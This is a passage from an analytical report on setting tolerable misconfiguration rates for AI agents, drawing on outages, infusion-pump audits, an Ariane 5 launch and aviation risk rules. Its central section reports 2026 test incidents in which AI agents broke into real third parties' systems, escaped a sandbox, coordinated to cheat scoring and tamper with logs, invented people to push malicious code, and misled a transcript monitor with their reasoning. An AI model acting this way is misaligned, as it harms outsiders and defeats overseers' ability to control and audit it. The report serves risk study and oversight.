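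The following month, a similar failure hit Cloudflare, whose network carries traffic for many websites. *Cloudflare outage on November 18, 2025* (Prince, 2025) describes how a change to database permissions put duplicate entries in a file that helps to identify automated visitors. Cloudflare's software normally used about 60 entries and had a limit of 200. The new file exceeded the limit, and the software crashed instead of rejecting it. Most core traffic was flowing again after about three hours.

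Cloudflare set its limit to control memory use, and the case shows that a hard limit needs a safe response when something reaches it. For example, a spending cap could stop an agent after it has cancelled an old appointment but before it has booked the new one.

As at CrowdStrike, software releases at Cloudflare went out in stages, while many configuration changes reached the whole network almost at once. In 2026, Cloudflare began rolling out most internal configuration changes gradually and automatically reversing those that cause trouble. Where possible, a server that cannot read a new file now keeps using the old one. The same precautions make sense for agents, because a deployer can change the instructions of a thousand agents as quickly as Cloudflare could change the configuration of its whole network.

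Configuration errors did not cause most of the largest cloud outages of 2026. *The 10 Biggest Cloud Outages Of 2026* (Haranas, 2026) attributes the year's major incidents mainly to software bugs, hardware limitations and cooling problems. *Microsoft outage blocks chlorine warnings, sending hotel guests to hospital* (Okunytė, 2026) reports that a Microsoft 365 outage in November blocked chlorine warnings at a German theme park hotel, where 15 guests were injured. Microsoft blamed a software defect that had gone unnoticed for over three months, according to *Microsoft blames its Microsoft 365 outage on a dormant July bug* (Constantin, 2026). A limit on misconfigurations would therefore not have protected the guests, who were third parties.

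### Infusion pumps

An infusion pump delivers a drug or fluid into a patient's vein at a rate that a nurse usually sets by hand. An auditor can check that rate against the prescription. Lyons, Furniss and colleagues (2018), in *Errors and discrepancies in the administration of intravenous infusions*, audited infusions at 16 English hospital trusts, organisations that each run one or more hospitals. At each trust, trained observers, usually a nurse and a pharmacist, compared the infusions in progress with prescriptions and local policy. In total they examined 2,008 infusions for 1,326 patients.

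The observers found at least one error in 11.5% of the infusions. In 53%, they found a discrepancy, meaning a deviation too minor to count as an error, such as a missing label. They judged 23 errors, affecting 1.1% of infusions, to be potentially harmful, and none likely to lengthen a hospital stay or cause lasting harm.

Most of these deviations concerned labels, paperwork and missing prescriptions. The closest equivalent to a misconfiguration is an infusion running at a different rate from the one prescribed. The observers found 152 of these, or 7.6% of the total, and classed 77 as errors and 75 as discrepancies. They considered 12 of the 152 (about one in 13) potentially harmful.

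That fraction resembles a conditional harm rate, the probability of harm given a wrong setting, but "potentially harmful" here mostly means that a patient would probably have needed extra monitoring or treatment to prevent harm. Eight of the 12 cases used gravity rather than a pump to deliver the fluid. That leaves at most four among roughly 1,840 infusions with pumps, or 0.2%.

Many of the wrong rates were also reasonable. Nurses had adjusted the flow to the patient's needs, or a doctor had changed the order without recording it properly, so the prescription was out of date. In other cases a well-meaning nurse caused the problem. One doctor had deliberately prescribed an antibiotic over three hours because the patient had poor kidney function, but the nurses assumed this was a mistake and gave it over the usual three to five minutes. An audit of agents would face the same difficulty, because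 a setting that differs from the written policy may be an improvement or a misunderstanding.

The overall error rate depends heavily on what the auditors count. Schnock, Dykes and colleagues (2017), in *The frequency of intravenous medication administration errors related to smart infusion pumps*, examined 1,164 administrations in ten American hospitals and found errors in 60%, more than five times the English figure. They counted many breaches of hospital policy that Lyons and colleagues would have called discrepancies. The rates of potentially harmful errors were much closer, at 0.4% (five cases) in America and 1.1% in England.

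Local rules also affect the count. Among the English trusts, the share of infusions with a discrepancy ranged from 13.5% to 100%, largely because some trusts had much stricter labelling policies. A hospital could lower its discrepancy rate by deleting a rule, so a regulator who wants to compare deployers needs to give them a common policy to measure against.

*Impact of Computerized Order Entry to Pharmacy Interface on Order-Infusion Pump Discrepancies* focuses more narrowly on pump settings, which differed from the orders in 54 of 303 drug infusions (18%) and 46 of 152 fluid infusions (30%). These audits took place after a computer link was introduced between the ordering system and the pharmacy. Compared with an earlier audit, discrepancies had fallen significantly for fluids but not for drugs.

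"Smart" pumps hold a library of drugs with preset limits and can warn a nurse who enters an unusual rate. In England, Lyons and colleagues found errors in 10.3% of infusions with smart pumps and 10.8% with other pumps. One reason for the small difference is that hospitals had not fully set up the safeguard. The library had no suitable entry for a third of the smart-pump infusions, and staff sometimes bypassed it when it did. The library was used for only 356 of 640 smart-pump infusions (56%). The study was too small to show whether the pumps prevent rare, severe overdoses.

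Automation can remove some of the errors. Skog, Rafie and colleagues (2022) studied a system that sends the prescription straight to the pump, so nobody has to type it in. In their abstract, which IVTeam reproduces, they report 16% fewer medication errors.

But fewer errors do not always mean less harm. Schnock and colleagues later tried a package of safety measures in nine hospitals. The total error rate fell, but the rate of potentially harmful errors did not change, according to the abstract on IVTeam. Such errors are so rare that the study could easily have missed a modest improvement. Even so, a deployer who reports fewer misconfigurations may have corrected mainly the harmless ones.

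### Ariane 5 flight VA241

On 25 January 2018 an Ariane 5 rocket took off from French Guiana with two satellites and flew in the wrong direction. Before launch, staff have to align the rocket's two inertial measurement units, which track its orientation and movement. Most missions to the intended type of orbit use an alignment value of 90 degrees, but this one needed 70. ESA's *Action plan approved for next Ariane 5 launches* (2018) confirms that the rocket received the usual value, which shifted its path 20 degrees to the south from the first seconds of flight.

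Both units had the same wrong value, so having two did not help. Arianespace, the launch operator, acknowledged that its standard quality checks had missed the mistake. ESA added that the simulator test before each launch did not verify a few of the settings because of their nature.

Seradata's *Arianespace knows cause of Ariane 5 flight deviation* (2018) describes local concern that the rocket had passed close to the town of Kourou and that nobody had tried to destroy it. Tracking stations farther along the planned route were pointing the wrong way, so for most of the flight nobody knew where the rocket was. The satellites reached orbit, but at an inclination of 20.6 degrees to the equator instead of 3. The townspeople were not harmed, but a setting they knew nothing about exposed them to a risk the mission's planners had not intended.

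An error rate over all launches would be a poor measure of this kind of mistake. Suppose 100 launches use the normal value and two need a different one, and staff forget to change it for one of the two. The error rate is one in 102 over all launches, but one in two for the launches that needed a change. Deployers who copy a standard template to every customer can make the same mistake. Their overall error rate may be low even when customers with unusual needs get the wrong settings, so an audit should sample those customers separately.

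### Which figures could inform a limit for agents

| Event | Counted among | Figure | Type | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Configuration release triggered the outage | Outages at Google, 2010–2017 | 31% | Share of causes | Google |
| IT or network problem caused the outage | Major outages, 2024 | 23% | Share of causes | CBINEWS |
| Faulty pattern set | Six releases of one type | 17% | Rate, tiny sample | CrowdStrike |
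| Infusion rate differed from prescription | 2,008 infusions, England | 7.6% | Error rate | Lyons and colleagues |
| Potentially harmful error of any kind | 2,008 infusions, England | 1.1% | Potential-harm rate | Lyons and colleagues |
| Potentially harmful error of any kind | 1,164 administrations, US | 0.4% | Potential-harm rate | Schnock and colleagues |
| Pump setting differed from order | 303 drug infusions | 18% | Error rate | *Impact of Computerized Order Entry to Pharmacy Interface on Order-Infusion Pump Discrepancies* |
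| Pump setting differed from order | 152 fluid infusions | 30% | Error rate | *Impact of Computerized Order Entry to Pharmacy Interface on Order-Infusion Pump Discrepancies* |

The share of failures due to each cause can help an operator decide where to look for problems, but it cannot be used to set a limit on the misconfiguration rate. CrowdStrike's one in six is an actual rate, but the sample is too small to be useful. Only the infusion studies compared a reasonably large number of settings with a written statement of what someone intended.

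They are most useful to a regulator as a rough guide to how often people make errors when they enter settings by hand under time pressure. Even if we count only the 77 rate deviations that Lyons and colleagues classed as errors, the rate is 3.8%. To meet a limit of one misconfigured deployment in 1,000, deployers would need an error rate nearly forty times lower. This may be achievable if software checks every setting, but a regulator should not assume that training and careful staff will be enough.

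The potential-harm figures apply much less well to agents. A pump does one thing, and a nurse who notices a problem can stop it, but an agent with a wrong permission can act on thousands of records before anybody looks. The hospital data give no reason to think that only one in 13 misconfigured agents would be dangerous.

The audit method would transfer easily to agents. On an unannounced day, two trained people could compare the settings of every running agent with a written policy and record both matches and deviations. They would miss most mistakes that staff correct quickly. If a nurse fixes a wrong rate after five minutes of an eight-hour infusion, an auditor who arrives at a random moment during the infusion has about a 1% chance of seeing it. A snapshot therefore estimates the share of operating hours with wrong settings. For an agent that can cause harm in the first minute, the regulator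 would also need a record of every change to its settings.

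## Configuration errors around AI agents

In the summer of 2026, three AI developers and a government institute disclosed that agents they were testing had acted against real people or organisations. The tests measured hacking skill, typically through capture-the-flag exercises, in which an agent has to find secret information on a simulated network. The testers usually switch off the filters that stop customers from using the model for attacks. Unlike trading accidents, these cases come with the testers' records of the runs in which nothing went wrong.

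### Anthropic's open connection

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, reviewed 141,006 runs after OpenAI reported that some of its own models had broken out of a sealed test. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that in six of those runs, Claude reached the internet and gained unauthorised access to real systems. Four of the six runs affected the same company, so Anthropic counted three incidents.

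Irregular, a firm that builds such exercises for AI developers, had supplied the test environments. Anthropic told Claude in its instructions that it was in a simulation without internet access. Because of a misunderstanding between the two companies, the internet connection was open, and neither company noticed. The tests therefore had two misconfigurations, an unintended internet connection and a false description of the environment. The instructions also set no limits on where Claude could look for the secret.

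In the four runs against one company, the exercise's fictional target had the same name as a real website. Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* explains that the initial review missed the website because it was not widely known. Irregular now wants to check names before each run, since anyone can register a matching address after the exercise is built. In another run, the model Claude Mythos 5 put harmful software on a public site, and 15 outside systems installed it in less than an hour. In the sixth run, an internal research model broke into a company's application, concluded that its target was real and stopped.

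Anthropic later discovered that its search had missed a batch of runs with internet access, which contained a fourth incident, from January 2026. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 had accidentally made its target unreachable and tried to abort the task, but the abort command failed because of another misconfiguration. The agent tried to give up seven more times during the run and broke into a third party's machine. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that a much wider scan of about 481 million transcripts found the same four incidents and no others of similar or worse severity.

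### One more affected run, a rate 3,000 times lower

The two reviews give very different rates:

6 / 141,006 ≈ 1 in 23,500

7 / 481,000,000 ≈ 1 in 69 million

The count of affected runs rose by one, but the rate fell by a factor of nearly 3,000. The second denominator includes training runs, tests unrelated to hacking and the logs of helper agents, many of which probably had no way to reach an outside system. A company could lower its rate further without making anyone safer by adding ten million records of agents correcting spelling.

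The first stage of Anthropic's two-stage scan flagged 9.2 million transcripts for signs of internet access, such as web addresses. Using these as the denominator gives a rate of 1 in 1.3 million. That isn't the right figure either, because an agent can mention a web address without having internet access.

Irregular says the incidents occurred in fewer than 1 in 10,000 of its "advanced simulations". The firm typically runs thousands of simulations or more before a model's release. At a rate of 1 in 10,000, the chance of at least one incident in 5,000 independent simulations is 1 − 0.9999⁵⁰⁰⁰, or about 39%.

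These figures count the runs in which an agent got into a real system. A misconfiguration rate would instead count every run with a connection that should have been closed, even if the agent never used it. Neither company's account includes that number. Anthropic describes the 141,006 runs as ones where Claude "could have obtained internet access", which does not establish how many connections were open.

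The missing number matters because the share of runs with a break-in is a product:

break-ins per run = misconfiguration rate × conditional harm rate

Anthropic's July review puts the break-in rate at about 1 in 23,500 runs, but gives almost no information about the two rates that multiply to produce it, which are the share of runs that were misconfigured and the share of those that led to a break-in. If 60 of the runs had an open connection, the misconfiguration rate was 0.04% and one misconfigured run in ten led to a break-in. If 60,000 had one, the misconfiguration rate was 43% and only one misconfigured run in 10,000 led to a break-in. A regulator would want to respond quite differently to the first case, where the testers were careful and the agent was dangerous, than to the second, where the testers were careless and the agent nearly always stayed where it belonged.

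Runs are also a misleading unit if one mistake affects many of them. All of Anthropic's incidents happened in environments from the same supplier. Irregular traces the problem to a single scenario and says a few of its customers were involved, but Anthropic describes a different scenario for each of its first three incidents. This is a common-cause failure, like a faulty template that reaches 30 haulage firms. The rate would be far higher than any of those above if it were counted by supplier or by environment.

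The number of known incidents may also be too low. The fourth incident went unnoticed for about seven months, and a search designed to find such cases missed it. The two affected organisations that Anthropic had reached by the end of July had not detected anything themselves. An operator that reports no incidents may have had some in a batch it did not check.

### How often a misconfigured agent does harm

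To estimate the conditional harm rate, Anthropic built a simulated version of the misconfigured exercise, in which the only solution lay outside the permitted scope. An AI auditor created the simulated environment and played the people in it. Anthropic counted the runs in which the agent took at least one severely harmful action, such as deceiving a person or breaking into a third party's system. Mythos 5 did so in 82% of 150 runs. Two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1, did so in 31% and 33%.

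A second group of scenarios involved ordinary software and data work rather than hacking. The agents could not finish this work without probing or breaking the boundary of their sandbox, the isolated environment in which they ran.

| Claude model | Severely harmful action in the misconfigured exercise | Attempt to leave the sandbox during ordinary work |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 | 21% | 56% |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 27% | 70% |
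| Opus 4.7 | 22% | 48% |
| Opus 4.8 | 39% | 35% |
| Mythos 5 | 82% | 59% |
| Sonnet 5 | 12% | 26% |
| Opus 5 | 31% | 15% |
| Mythos 5.1 | 33% | 0% |

Anthropic warns against using these results to rank models precisely, but the differences between the columns are large. Mythos 5.1 went from 33% to zero and Sonnet 4.6 from 27% to 70%, so a deployer cannot assume that a model's conditional harm rate in one setting will hold in another. Newer models were not always safer. In the misconfigured exercise, Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 had higher rates than Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7.

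The 82% figure would be a poor estimate of what happens when an office manager gives a calendar bot the wrong permission, because the auditor was trying to provoke bad behaviour and the task had no legitimate solution. Anthropic does not know how often such conditions arise in real use. In every run with severe harm, the agent's written reasoning also correctly described its surroundings as fake in some respect. Some of these agents might have stopped if they had been dealing with real people.

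The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that evaluates advanced models, ran one hacking challenge 122 times with seven models that had live internet access. UK AISI's *Incident Report* says that agents took unsanctioned action against real people and organisations in 10 of those runs (8%). According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), nine of the 10 were among the 43 runs with Mythos 5 (21%). The tenth was one of 35 runs with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol (3%). None of the 44 runs with the other five models was affected.

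The institute had opened the connection in every run, so the denominator is known here. The 21% figure is therefore the closest available to a conditional harm rate for Mythos 5 outside a simulation. It is about a quarter of the rate in Anthropic's exercise, though the tasks and the definitions of a harmful action differed.

The British sample is small, and its runs affected each other. One agent left public messages offering to collaborate with others on the same challenge, along with instructions for reusing accounts it had set up. Later agents found and used them. Ten connected runs contain less information than ten independent ones, so standard confidence limits would make the rate look more certain than it is.

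The 8% also measures harmful actions, not damage. In the most serious case, an agent submitted malicious code to a public software project and invented several people to press for its approval. The project's human maintainer rejected the code. UK AISI found no resulting real-world harm, but acknowledged that several cases came close to causing harm and that avoiding it depended on someone being alert.

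### When the open connection was intended

Ciaran Martin, the founding head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, said in Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again* that people had lumped together different failures. OpenAI's agents found a way out of containment. Anthropic and Meta had connected their tests to the internet by accident. UK AISI had opened the connection on purpose, so that agents could download tools and work under the same conditions as a human attacker.

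A count of departures from the testers' intentions would therefore leave out the British connection but include some of the task prompts. In some runs, a misconfigured prompt led the agent to conclude, wrongly, that it could not solve the challenge without going beyond the intended scope. UK AISI thinks nearly impossible tasks make agents more likely to break rules. But some agents broke rules even when they had all the instructions they needed, so better prompts would have prevented only some of the violations.

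The connection may still count as a misconfiguration under the "should have intended" test. UK AISI had judged the risk of open access acceptable for earlier models and admits that it did not revisit the decision quickly enough as models became more capable. Citigroup's staff made a similar mistake when they left a pandemic-era trading threshold in place for two years. If the connection counts, all 122 runs were misconfigured. If only the prompts count, the rate is lower, but the institute's summary gives the count only as "a number of runs". A regulator would need to decide whether the connection counts before comparing testers.

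### Operational failure or dangerous agent

In July, Anthropic considered its incidents closer to an operational failure than a model failure. Claude had been told it had no internet access, so it was arguably reasonable for it to treat everything it found as part of the simulation. Anthropic was also somewhat reassured that the internal research model, the most recent of the three, stopped when it recognised a real target.

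By September, Anthropic had changed its view. It conceded that it should not have made strong claims about what Claude believed based on what Claude wrote. It now faulted the models for biased reasoning, which explained away evidence that the internet was real, and for recklessness in pursuing the task.

Part of the evidence came from showing separate copies of Mythos 5 individual computer outputs from its run, without the surrounding context. The copies judged 79% of the outputs to be signs of a real system, while the model had clearly done so for about 1% during the run itself. The outputs contained the necessary information, and the model could interpret it correctly when it was not in the middle of an attack.

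Anthropic also restarted the run from chosen points after editing what the agent had seen. One of these points was just before Mythos 5 committed to publishing the harmful software. There, stronger evidence that the internet was real led it to write that its target might be real in about 88% of restarts, up from about 11%, but it continued in about 45% either way. Only an unambiguous statement that the system was live on the public internet stopped it from using the original route, and in 22% of those restarts it looked for a simulated alternative.

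Claude Opus 4.7, the model that had attacked the company with the unlucky name, responded instead to being told that access was not permitted. It had already written that the company was real but assumed that the organisers had arranged its participation, and adding proof that the business had existed for years made no difference. A notice on the company's system that access was not permitted reduced the share of restarts in which the model took any action against the company from 69% to 23%, and a firm prohibition in the operator's instructions reduced it to zero. So for this model, the missing statement about authorisation was probably a more important misconfiguration than the false statement about the internet.

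When Anthropic restarted the internal model from the point where it had originally decided to stop, the model backed away only about 5.5% of the time. One good outcome is therefore weak evidence that an agent is reliable, because the same model in the same situation can act differently on the next attempt.

The September view rests on stronger evidence than the July one because it uses experiments as well as the agent's own explanations. But Anthropic still believes that none of the incidents would have happened if the environments had been sealed as planned. As at Knight Capital, the damage required both a wrong set-up and software that behaved badly under it.

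Anthropic was also assessing its own product. It reports that its researchers sometimes disagreed about what it means for a model to believe something. METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems, has agreed to investigate all four incidents, with access to the transcripts and Anthropic's staff. The initial agreement was for eight weeks, with an option to extend.

UK AISI's researchers have also found similar behaviour in models from two companies. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) describes simulated replays of the most serious British run. During long tasks, an agent's software periodically condenses its earlier work into a summary. The researchers added evidence to this summary that the maintainer was a real person unconnected to the test. With 16 such edits, Mythos 5 usually answered, when asked directly, that an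 attack would harm a real person, but it continued the attack in every replay. When the researchers also added a section telling it not to attack, it still did so in 3 of 25 replays.

Järviniemi and colleagues compared seven models. Six of them, including two from OpenAI, frequently attacked in situations where they had said that doing so would harm real people. This result depends partly on the question, since only three models showed a clear gap between words and actions when the researchers asked just whether the maintainer was real. The seventh model, Claude Opus 5.5, never attacked, but its reasoning more often mentioned that it might be in a test. A low attack rate in a simulation can therefore mean that an agent is safe, or that it has recognised the simulation. The researchers left OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra out of the comparison because it recognised the simulation too often for them to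 trust the results.

### What a written boundary can do

These experiments also suggest that instructions protect a deployer less as the agent takes more steps after reading them. In the Mythos 5 run, Anthropic inserted a reminder that only the systems named in the task were in scope. The agent stopped in 90% of restarts when the reminder was the last thing it had read, in 55% when one step came between the reminder and the decision, and in 40% when three steps did. The original runs lasted about 10 to 34 hours and contained up to about 2,000 actions, so far more than three steps could separate an initial instruction from a later decision.

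That decline may not hold over thousands of steps or in other models. But an instruction to an agent is not a hard limit like a spending ceiling, which works as well on the thousandth payment as on the first. The instruction's effect may depend on how recently the agent read it.

In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), Anthropic asks outside testers to write boundaries as instructions ("You should not access the internet") rather than descriptions ("You do not have internet access"). If somebody leaves the connection open by mistake, the instruction still applies, whereas the description becomes false and the agent has to work out what that implies. The office manager at the clinic could likewise write "do not change any other doctor's calendar" instead of "you can only see one calendar".

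Anthropic's other requests include checking that the environment is sealed before every evaluation, confirming that the task has a solution, and watching each run as it happens. Anthropic says that before July it relied largely on one layer of defence, the configuration of the environment.

### OpenAI's sealed test

The OpenAI case had a different cause. OpenAI's models escaped an isolated environment by exploiting a previously unknown software flaw, then reached the internal systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets.

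For METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), two METR staff members and a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent a total of six days at OpenAI. Summarising the investigation, Greenblatt (2026) reports that about 1,200 agents in separate sandboxes used an unsanctioned message board between 7 and 13 July. Within four hours, they found a way to cheat on the test. They then cooperated for days to get the scoring system to accept it, and some tried to tamper with logs.

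An unknown flaw in the sandbox is a software defect, not a misconfiguration, because no available setting would have been correct. If that flaw was the only way out, preventing every misconfiguration would not have protected Hugging Face. A limit on misconfigurations covers one path to harm, and that path may account for a smaller share of the total risk as agents get better at finding flaws.

Once agents can use a message board to exchange what they have learned, one agent's success becomes available to all of them, so an operator with 1,200 separate sandboxes cannot assume 1,200 independent chances of failure, most of them harmless. Scientific American reports that after OpenAI rebuilt the system, revoked credentials and deleted the board, the agents re-created it by another method. Deleting the board therefore did not remove the risk, whereas withdrawing CrowdStrike's faulty file had stopped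 new crashes.

### Faulty training environments

Developers also misconfigure the environments in which they train agents. In April 2026 Anthropic froze changes to these environments for about a month to overhaul them. During the freeze it flagged more than 10% of the environments in use for problems including broken tasks, misconfiguration and reward hacking, in which a model earns its reward without doing the work. It reinstated the flagged environments only after repairs.

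Unlike a share of incidents, this figure has a proper denominator, but it includes other defects and Anthropic does not give a breakdown, so it is not a misconfiguration rate. Detection was also imperfect, since human reviewers dismissed some correct warnings as false alarms and some faulty environments were not flagged. One environment can be used for many training runs, so 10% of environments could account for much more or much less than 10% of training.

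A broken training task can make a model more dangerous later, even though it does not hurt outsiders directly. To test this, Anthropic deliberately trained a model on 80 real environments in which cheating was possible, then ran it in a simplified simulation of the Hugging Face case. The model attacked the simulated company in 38% of runs, with an uncertainty range of roughly 26% to 52%. Eight of Anthropic's released models never did so in the same simulation.

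An error in a developer's training can raise the conditional harm rate of every copy of the model that customers deploy. Those customers may then expose outsiders to more harm, with no way of noticing, even if their own misconfiguration rate hasn't changed.

Developers also affect the rate through deliberate choices. Anthropic trained two versions of Mythos 5, one of which practised on tasks it could not complete legitimately and was rewarded only for accepting failure. Employees found the version without this practice much more usable, so Anthropic released it. The company now calls leaving out the practice a mistake. In a later comparison, a version trained on a wider range of such tasks averaged 2.8 for biased reasoning, on a scale from 1 (best) to 10, compared with 4.1 for the released model. A deployer who has worked out how many misconfigurations are tolerable with one model needs to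 repeat the work when the developer replaces it.

### From test environments to ordinary deployments

Anthropic and UK AISI caution against drawing conclusions about everyday use from these incidents. Anthropic considers the behaviour unlikely when nobody has told the agent to conduct a cyberattack, and UK AISI sees no clear sign of similar activity outside tests. Customers' agents also normally run with safeguards that the testers had switched off.

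Anthropic found that its filters against cyberattacks would have blocked all three incidents it studied in depth. Another safeguard, the "auto mode" of its programming tool Claude Code, reviews an agent's proposed actions and denies those that look harmful or unintended. It would have denied 66% of Mythos 5's actions and 55% of Opus 4.7's, but only 7% of the internal model's, perhaps because that run looked like a normal exercise.

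A third safeguard is a monitor that reviews transcripts after the event. It flagged only about 1% of Mythos 5's actions, because it accepted the agent's written reasoning that everything was simulated. When Anthropic removed the reasoning and left only the instructions, actions and results, the monitor flagged about 50%. The faulty reasoning that accompanied the harmful actions also made the monitor less likely to flag them. Multiplying the agent's failure rate by the monitor's would therefore have greatly underestimated how often both would fail together.

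A filter against cyberattacks does little for the clinic, since deleting a day's appointments does not look like hacking. In some of Mythos 5's training tasks on mock websites and office applications, a flaw made the intended solution unavailable. The agent sometimes guessed passwords, invented data or, in one case, paid with a colleague's card, reasoning that it was in a sandbox. Anthropic found such behaviour in about 1 in 4,000 training runs, and the agent was right about the sandbox each time. The clinic's calendar bot could reason the same way, but affect real patients' appointments, if its instructions said it was working on a test copy when somebody had connected it to the live appointment book.

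There is much less evidence from commercial use. Neither single cases, such as Amazon's disruption in December 2025, nor the incidents Wang and colleagues collected can be used to calculate a conditional harm rate.

A deployer can fill this gap by copying the method, but not by reusing the figures of 82%, 21% or 1 in 23,500. The company behind the clinics' bot could make an isolated copy of the appointment book, deliberately give the bot permission to change every calendar, and have it handle several hundred ordinary requests such as "clear my Friday". The share of trials in which the bot deletes another doctor's appointments would estimate the conditional harm rate for that model, that mistake and those requests. The company would have to repeat the trials for other likely mistakes and check the bot's reasoning for signs that it had detected the test.

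## Calculating a misconfiguration limit from a harm limit

Once a deployer has an estimate of how often misconfigured agents do harm, it can work backwards from a harm limit to an error rate. The calculation multiplies the links between a wrong setting and the damage:

runs per year × misconfiguration rate × conditional harm rate × share of harmful actions that pass the barriers × share of those that cause serious damage ≤ harm limit

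Solving for the misconfiguration rate gives

misconfiguration rate ≤ harm limit / (runs per year × conditional harm rate × share passing × share serious)

Take the port where 30 haulage firms use agents to book lorry slots, and suppose that the agents complete a million runs a year between them. The port's regulator defines a serious event as two hours in which most hauliers cannot book. It accepts one per century, or 0.01 a year. A misconfigured agent floods the timetable with duplicate bookings in three runs out of ten, a conditional harm rate close to what Anthropic measured for two of its newer models in a deliberately misconfigured exercise. The port's filter misses one flood in ten. One in ten of the missed floods comes at a busy enough time to lock most hauliers out. The highest acceptable misconfiguration rate is then

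0.01 / (1,000,000 × 0.3 × 0.1 × 0.1) ≈ 0.0000033

or about 3.3 misconfigured runs per million. Going forwards through the chain confirms this. The 3.3 misconfigured runs a year cause one flood a year, one flood a decade gets past the filter, and one a century locks the hauliers out. If the firms switched to a model with a conditional harm rate of 0.8, the port could allow only 1.25 misconfigured runs per million.

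"One per century" is an average, so a port that exactly meets the limit has a 1% chance of a serious event in its first year and a 63% chance of at least one in its first hundred years.

Nuclear engineers draw such chains as event trees, which branch at each step into the possible outcomes. The formula follows one path through such a tree. *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (2025) recommends that AI developers similarly break paths to harm into discrete, measurable steps. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) warns that the classical method assumes engineers can list most ways of failing in advance, an assumption that poorly fits language models in open-ended environments. An agent might, for example, cancel other firms' slots to make room for its own. If nobody had drawn that path, the calculation would leave out its harm, which would still count toward the harm limit. The regulator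 may therefore have to lower the ceiling of 3.3 per million.

Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues (2025), in *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI*, try to reduce such omissions by giving analysts a taxonomy to work through. It covers a system's capabilities, its knowledge, what it can act on and whom it can affect. This makes the search more systematic, but analysts still can't prove that their list is complete.

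### Which uncertainty matters most

Doubling any term in the denominator halves the allowed rate, so the uncertainty that matters most is in the term whose estimate could be off by the largest factor. The table varies one term at a time. The range for the conditional harm rate is the spread across eight Claude models in Anthropic's exercise, and the other ranges are invented.

| Term | Estimate | Range | Allowed misconfigured runs per million |
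|---|---|---|---|
| Runs per year | 1,000,000 | 900,000 to 1,100,000 | 3.7 to 3.0 |
| Conditional harm rate | 0.3 | 0.12 to 0.82 | 8.3 to 1.2 |
| Share passing the barriers | 0.1 | 0.01 to 1 | 33 to 0.33 |
| Share causing serious damage | 0.1 | 0.05 to 0.2 | 6.7 to 1.7 |

The port can get the number of runs from its logs, and old timetables show how often the port is busy enough for a flood to lock people out. The conditional harm rate is much less certain, but it cannot exceed 1. A regulator who assumed that every misconfigured run does harm would still allow one misconfigured run per million.

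The barriers are the biggest problem in this example. A working filter might stop 99 floods in 100, but it stops none if somebody has switched it off by mistake. The port therefore needs to know how long such a mistake could go unnoticed. FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024), guidance for aircraft manufacturers from the US aviation regulator, gives a rule of thumb that for hidden failures that could contribute to an accident, the failure rate multiplied by the time the failure can stay hidden should not exceed 1 in 1,000. If staff accidentally disable the filter once every two years on average, the port would have to check it about every 17 hours.

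An analyst who measures the last two terms separately can also get the wrong limit. Suppose that 90 of every 100 floods are small and the filter stops them all. The other ten are so large that they crash the filter, and each locks the hauliers out. A tenth of floods get through and a tenth cause serious damage. Multiplying these shares gives one serious event per 100 floods, but the real figure is ten, because the same floods are in both groups. The share causing serious damage has to be measured only among floods that get through the filter. Here that share is 100%, and the allowed rate falls to 0.33 per million.

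Another mistake is to average the possible limits instead of the possible conditional harm rates. Suppose the firms think their agents' conditional harm rate is equally likely to be 0.1 or 0.8. The corresponding limits are 10 and 1.25 misconfigured runs per million, which average 5.6. But the average conditional harm rate is 0.45, which allows only 2.2 per million. If the port used 5.6 as its limit, it should expect two and a half times as much harm as the regulator accepts.

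When manufacturers cannot validate an assumption that their safety case depends on, the FAA tells them to add conservatism or show that the uncertainty does not change the conclusion. They may later use in-service data to relax some of that conservatism. A regulator of agents could start with a conditional harm rate of 1 and lower it for firms whose trials convincingly support a lower rate.

### Dividing the limit among causes

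The calculation so far assigns the whole harm limit to misconfigurations. Software defects, intruders and correctly configured agents can also lock hauliers out, so the limit has to be divided among all four causes.

Aircraft designers use a well-known figure that came from such a division. A failure condition that would normally destroy the aircraft may occur at most about once per billion flight hours. FAA traces this to the certification of Concorde in the 1960s, when British regulators put the rate of severe accidents at about one per million flight hours. They roughly estimated that 10% of these resulted from the design of aircraft systems, which left one per 10 million hours for all such failures together. Checking that every hazard added up to less than this total proved impractical. The regulators therefore assumed that an aircraft had no more than 100 catastrophic failure conditions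 and gave each an equal share:

1/1,000,000 × 1/10 × 1/100 = 1/1,000,000,000 per flight hour

The 10% was a rough estimate and the 100 an assumption. An aircraft with 300 such conditions, each exactly at its limit, would have three times the intended total. The FAA defends the one-in-a-billion limit on the grounds that aircraft designed this way have proved acceptably safe. It adds that the limit is not a target for the accident rate, and that a calculated probability below it is not enough if experience indicates that the failure can happen. The FAA also does not allow any single failure to cause a catastrophe, however improbable that failure is.

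The aircraft figure is a weaker precedent for human mistakes. Manufacturers must consider errors by crews and mechanics, but the FAA does not regard it as feasible to calculate the probabilities of those errors.

The port's regulator can still divide the harm limit in the same way. It might reserve half the limit for causes other than misconfiguration and divide the rest equally among five kinds of wrong setting. Each kind could then cause at most 0.001 serious events a year, which would allow 0.33 misconfigured runs per million, or one every three years. Equal shares are easy to explain but can waste money. If the firms can cheaply prevent agents from connecting to the live system during tests, the regulator could give that mistake a smaller share and leave more for mistakes that are harder to prevent.

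The ban on catastrophic single failures would also be useful, because a single wrong setting could then lock the hauliers out only if a separate barrier also failed.

### Dividing the limit among firms

If the regulator allocates the whole harm limit to misconfigurations, the port can have 3.3 misconfigured runs a year, shared among 30 firms. Suppose the largest firm makes 200,000 of the million runs and the smallest makes 10,000.

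| Method | Largest firm | Smallest firm |
|---|---|---|
| Equal shares | One misconfigured run in 9 years (0.56 per million) | One in 9 years (11 per million) |
| Shares by use | One in 18 months (3.3 per million) | One in 30 years (3.3 per million) |

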